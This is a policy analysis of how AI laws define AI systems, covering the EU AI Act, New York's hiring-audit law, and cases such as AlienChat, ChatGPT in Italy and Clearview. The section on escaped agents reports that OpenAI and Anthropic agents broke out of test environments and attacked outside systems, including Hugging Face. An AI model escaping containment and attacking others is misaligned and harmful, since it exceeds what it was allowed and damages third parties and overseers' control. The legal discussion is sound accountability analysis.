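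Article 17 requires providers to set out in writing who is responsible for what within their own organisation. Providers can scale these procedures to their size, as long as they keep the rigour needed to comply. The Omnibus kept that rule and added a specific mention of smaller companies.

The fundamental rights impact assessment reaches furthest beyond the software. Before a public body uses a system for most of the listed purposes, it must describe the process the system will be part of, the people the system could harm and what will happen if the harm occurs. The Dutch tax authority would have had to describe how it treated families with high risk scores, which might have exposed the rule that they could lose a year's benefit over a missing receipt. But the assessment wouldn't have forbidden the rule. The duty also wouldn't apply to a hospital alarm that is high-risk only because it is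 a medical device.

The Omnibus lets deployers reuse parts of their data protection assessments and requires the Commission's AI Office to produce a questionnaire for deployers. These changes avoid duplicate work, but they also make it easier to finish the assessment without asking people who could be affected, such as a single parent, how having to repay €10,800 would affect them.

The weak point of this arrangement is that none of the duties in the table apply to software outside the definition of an AI system, however much harm the people and institutions around it cause. A scheme like Robodebt would probably fall outside the definition.

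### The postponed dates

None of the high-risk duties applies yet. The Omnibus moved the starting dates back.

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as recruitment and welfare | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The European Union says the delay happened because the technical standards that would tell providers how to comply were not ready on time, and neither were the national authorities that would supervise those providers.

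The Act treats older systems more leniently. If a provider puts a system on the market before the relevant date, the high-risk duties apply only once somebody significantly changes its design, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private hospital could therefore buy the alarm in July 2028, halve its night staff in 2029 and still have no high-risk duties under the Act, because the software's design hasn't changed. The Act's duties on deployers don't fix this problem with the narrow definition, since they too would apply only after a significant design change, and the hospital's most dangerous change was to its staffing.

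One duty under the Act that already applies has become weaker. Providers and deployers of any AI system used to have to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough for their work. They now have to take measures to "support the development of AI literacy", but they don't have to guarantee any particular level, so a company can comply by offering a course even if its employees learn very little from it.

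### New York's hiring law

New York City included the human role in its definition. Its Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, covers tools that help employers decide whom to hire or promote. An employer that uses one must have an independent auditor test it each year for unequal effects by sex and race, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

Software counts as such a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human decisions. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on human judgment or other factors.

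Suppose an employer gives a software score 40% of the weight in its decision, an interview 35% and references 25%. The law applies because the score has the largest weight. If the employer then raises the interview to 45% and cuts references to 15%, the law no longer applies, although the score still has 40%. The software may influence the result as much as before if the interviewers see the score before they meet the candidate and let it affect their marks.

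*Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) looked for the law's effects a few months after it began. The researchers trained 155 students to search employers' websites as job seekers would, for up to 30 minutes each. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit report and 13 a notice to candidates. Among the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York, 14 had posted a report and 12 a notice.

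These numbers can't show how many employers broke the law. An employer that posted nothing might not use such software, might have decided that its software didn't qualify, or might be breaking the rules, and outsiders couldn't tell which. The researchers called this "null compliance". When they wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law didn't apply to them.

The published audits looked suspiciously good. An audit reports impact ratios, which divide the rate at which software selects one group by the rate for the group it selects most often. If it selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. American employers usually treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, although Local Law 144 sets no minimum. Only nine of 386 published ratios were below 0.8. In a companion study, auditors said some clients had paid for an audit and then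 declined to post it. An employer with a bad result has a reason not to post it, since the city's penalties are at most $547,500 a year and a discrimination case can cost much more.

The sample consisted mainly of employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so it provides little evidence about warehouses or restaurants. The students also didn't apply for jobs, so they would have missed any notice that employers sent only to applicants.

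The law was also poorly enforced. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a December 2025 audit by the state comptroller of the city agency that enforces the law. The agency had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. Three quarters of the staff's test calls to the city's complaint line never reached the agency, which a clearer definition wouldn't have fixed.

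The agency has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, which include interviewing employers and watching demonstrations of their tools. These steps could reveal how much weight managers give a score. The law firm Fisher Phillips describes proposed state bills that would go further by covering employers whose managers keep the leading role in decisions. The bills would also let applicants sue employers, developers and vendors.

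The EU's AI Act has a similar exemption. A system for a listed use isn't high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it doesn't materially influence the decision. But a provider that relies on this exemption has to document its reasoning before it sells the system, and register the system in an EU database. An authority can then ask for the reasoning, whereas a New York employer that decides it is exempt doesn't have to publish anything.

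### AlienChat, ChatGPT in Italy and Clearview

Courts and regulators have already had to decide whether to act against a model, a product or a collection of data. Sun and colleagues discuss three cases in which that choice mattered.

AlienChat was a Chinese chatbot app with paid subscriptions. Its two developers built it on another company's language model. In September 2025 a court in Shanghai convicted them of producing obscene material for profit, and they had appealed by January 2026. They had argued that the ability to write sexual content came from the model and that their app merely gave people access to it. The court instead considered how they had changed the standing instructions to the model, configured its safety limits and designed the conversations in ways that encouraged explicit replies.

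Both sides could be right about the technology, since the model supplied the ability to produce explicit replies and the developers made such replies routine. The developers were on trial for what their app regularly produced, so their choices were the better basis for judging responsibility. Comparing the same model's replies with and without their instructions would have been stronger evidence than any definition. The court's reasoning doesn't clear every model supplier, because a model that produced such material under ordinary instructions would be a different case.

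OpenAI made both ChatGPT and the model behind it. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority temporarily restricted ChatGPT, partly because it found that OpenAI had no proper legal basis for using personal data to train the model. The service returned the next month, after OpenAI added explanations and ways for people to exercise their rights. The authority later fined the company €15 million.

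The order applied only to OpenAI's service in Italy, but the disputed data had already shaped the model's parameters. OpenAI didn't say publicly whether it had removed or isolated the data. If a separate Italian company had run the service on OpenAI's model, it could have obeyed an order to stop the service but not an order to undo the training. An authority that wants the training corrected therefore has to act against whoever trained the model.

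Clearview AI, which sells facial recognition, had collected more than 50 billion images of faces from the internet by 2024 and turned them into strings of numbers that a program can compare. The company described its algorithm as neutral and separate from this database. An American settlement, in which Clearview admitted no liability, largely followed this separation. It barred Clearview from giving database access to most private organisations, and to anyone in Illinois for five years, but allowed it to sell the algorithm alone. Authorities in the EU, Canada and Australia treated the strings of numbers as biometric data about identifiable people and banned the company from operating.

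The algorithm and the database are separable. The program can't identify a stranger without stored faces for comparison, but a buyer that already has a large collection of photographs can supply its own. So the settlement protects people in Clearview's database better than people in other databases.

Sun and colleagues accept that differences in privacy law explain most of the disagreement between countries. Even if the database were called part of the AI system, a court would still have to decide whether a string of numbers is personal data. In all three cases, clear vocabulary helps identify who could change what, but it doesn't answer the legal question.

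### Escaped agents and the research exemption

The newest disputes concern companies that were testing their own AI. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, during a cybersecurity test. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026) reports that California sued on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The suit is less than three weeks old, and the allegation has not been proven. Its success depends on what OpenAI could have foreseen and what precautions it took. Whether the test network was a "component" of the AI system matters much less, because OpenAI was responsible for both.

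The European Commission also plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, as early as December, according to a Bloomberg report that Reuters relayed on 4 December. Both companies had disclosed that agents escaped test environments and attacked other systems. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) says that by mid-October the Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act doesn't cover such tests, because it exempts research.

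The text Osborne Clarke reproduces partly supports that argument. The Act doesn't apply to research, testing or development before a system or model goes on the market or into service. It also exempts systems and models developed and used solely for scientific research.

However, the exemption for testing ends when the product is released, so as worded it wouldn't protect later tests of a model that customers already use. It would also be hard to argue that a model built for sale is purely scientific. And the exemption excludes "testing in real world conditions", which describes what happened when the agents attacked outsiders.

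The companies could reply that the Act defines real-world testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation. That definition fits a planned trial in a hospital better than an agent that escapes from an exercise. On this reading, a company would face more duties if it deliberately tested an agent on the internet than if it let one escape by mistake. That would be a strange result, but the wording allows it, and only a court can settle the matter. Exempt tests must still comply with other EU law.

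### Vagueness

These cases put pressure on lawmakers to widen the definition. If a statute defined an AI system as software together with the people, data and processes that make it work, an inspector at the hospital would have to decide whether the system included the laboratory that sends blood results and the agency that supplies night nurses. The laboratory and the agency would want to know in advance whether the definition covered them.

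Chen and Metcalf, in *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy*, support a wider view of AI but concede that official policy sometimes leaves the word "sociotechnical" undefined, and that some technologists have used it to dismiss social problems they would rather not deal with. The term is a poor basis for imposing fines because even its supporters find it imprecise.

New York's definition is practical evidence for the objection. It adds only one human element, the weight people give to a score, and that was enough to make compliance impossible for outsiders to measure. A definition that also added data production and management would give companies more facts to describe in their own favour.

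But the AI Act also contains many vague words, such as "necessary" support and "appropriate" measures. These cause fewer problems because they describe the duties of organizations that the law already covers. A hospital that knows it is a deployer has to keep records, and a regulator can use them to argue that staff training was too short. Guidance and court rulings can clarify the standard over time. When a vague word determines whether the law applies, a company can settle the question privately and leave no record for a regulator to challenge.

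The objection is therefore a strong reason to reject a wide definition, but only a weak reason to reject wide duties. Facts that only the company can observe, such as how much a manager trusts a score, belong in the duties. Even without those facts, a narrow definition will have disputed cases, as the EU's trouble with chess programs and logistic regression shows.

### Divided responsibility

A wide definition might also divide responsibility among so many parties that none of them is accountable. If the supplier, the hospital, the laboratory and the staffing agency are all parts of "the system", each can blame the other three when a patient dies.

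This could weaken safety, as a hypothetical example shows. A backup pager service would cost the hospital €40,000 a year and prevent harm worth €100,000. If the hospital has to pay for all the harm, the service is worth buying. If the law splits the cost of the harm equally among four organisations, the service saves the hospital only €25,000, which is less than its price, so the hospital has a financial reason not to buy it. The other three organisations have the same reason, so nobody buys it.

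Chen and Metcalf argue that a sociotechnical view instead expands responsibility, because developers can no longer treat their part as finished once a product is in use. A narrow map of the hospital might show only the supplier and the nurse, leaving the nurse as a moral crumple zone who takes the blame for other people's decisions. A wider map also shows the managers who lowered the threshold without adding staff.

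The reply works if the law turns the map into separate duties and names who holds each one. Sun and colleagues don't mind where companies draw the line between model and system, as long as "some identifiable entity" bears each obligation. In the example, the law could make the supplier responsible for what the alarm detects and the hospital alone responsible for ensuring that alarms reach someone, so the hospital would buy the pagers.

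The EU bans that took effect on 2 December 2026 set separate tests for providers and deployers, so neither can avoid responsibility by blaming the other. The bans cover AI that makes realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the ban if its system is meant for this, or if such material is a foreseeable and repeatable result and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. A deployer breaks it by using a system for that purpose.

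The reply fails when nobody fills one of the roles. A person who uses AI for purely private reasons isn't a deployer under the Act, so the deployer's half of the ban doesn't cover a teenager who makes such an image of a classmate at home, though criminal law may still apply. The man who asks a chatbot about his chest pain has no deployer between him and the provider, so no organisation has to train anyone, watch for mistakes or keep a log on his behalf.

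It also fails when whoever holds a duty lacks the means to carry it out. If a hospital turns an ordinary chatbot into a high-risk tool for screening patients, the hospital becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties. Under the European Union's amended rules, the original company must then hand over documentation, disclose known failures and give access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system. This exception is fair to a company that gave a warning, but it leaves the hospital responsible for software that it may be unable to examine, so the hospital would be sensible not to use it.

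Giving more parties legal duties achieves little if nobody checks whether they comply. Local Law 144 clearly places duties on employers, but the city agency still missed most of the potential problems in the audits it reviewed. If the law had also covered vendors, the same agency would have overlooked problems there too. The right to sue in the proposed state bills would make applicants less dependent on the agency, but applicants can't use that right if they never learn that they were scored.
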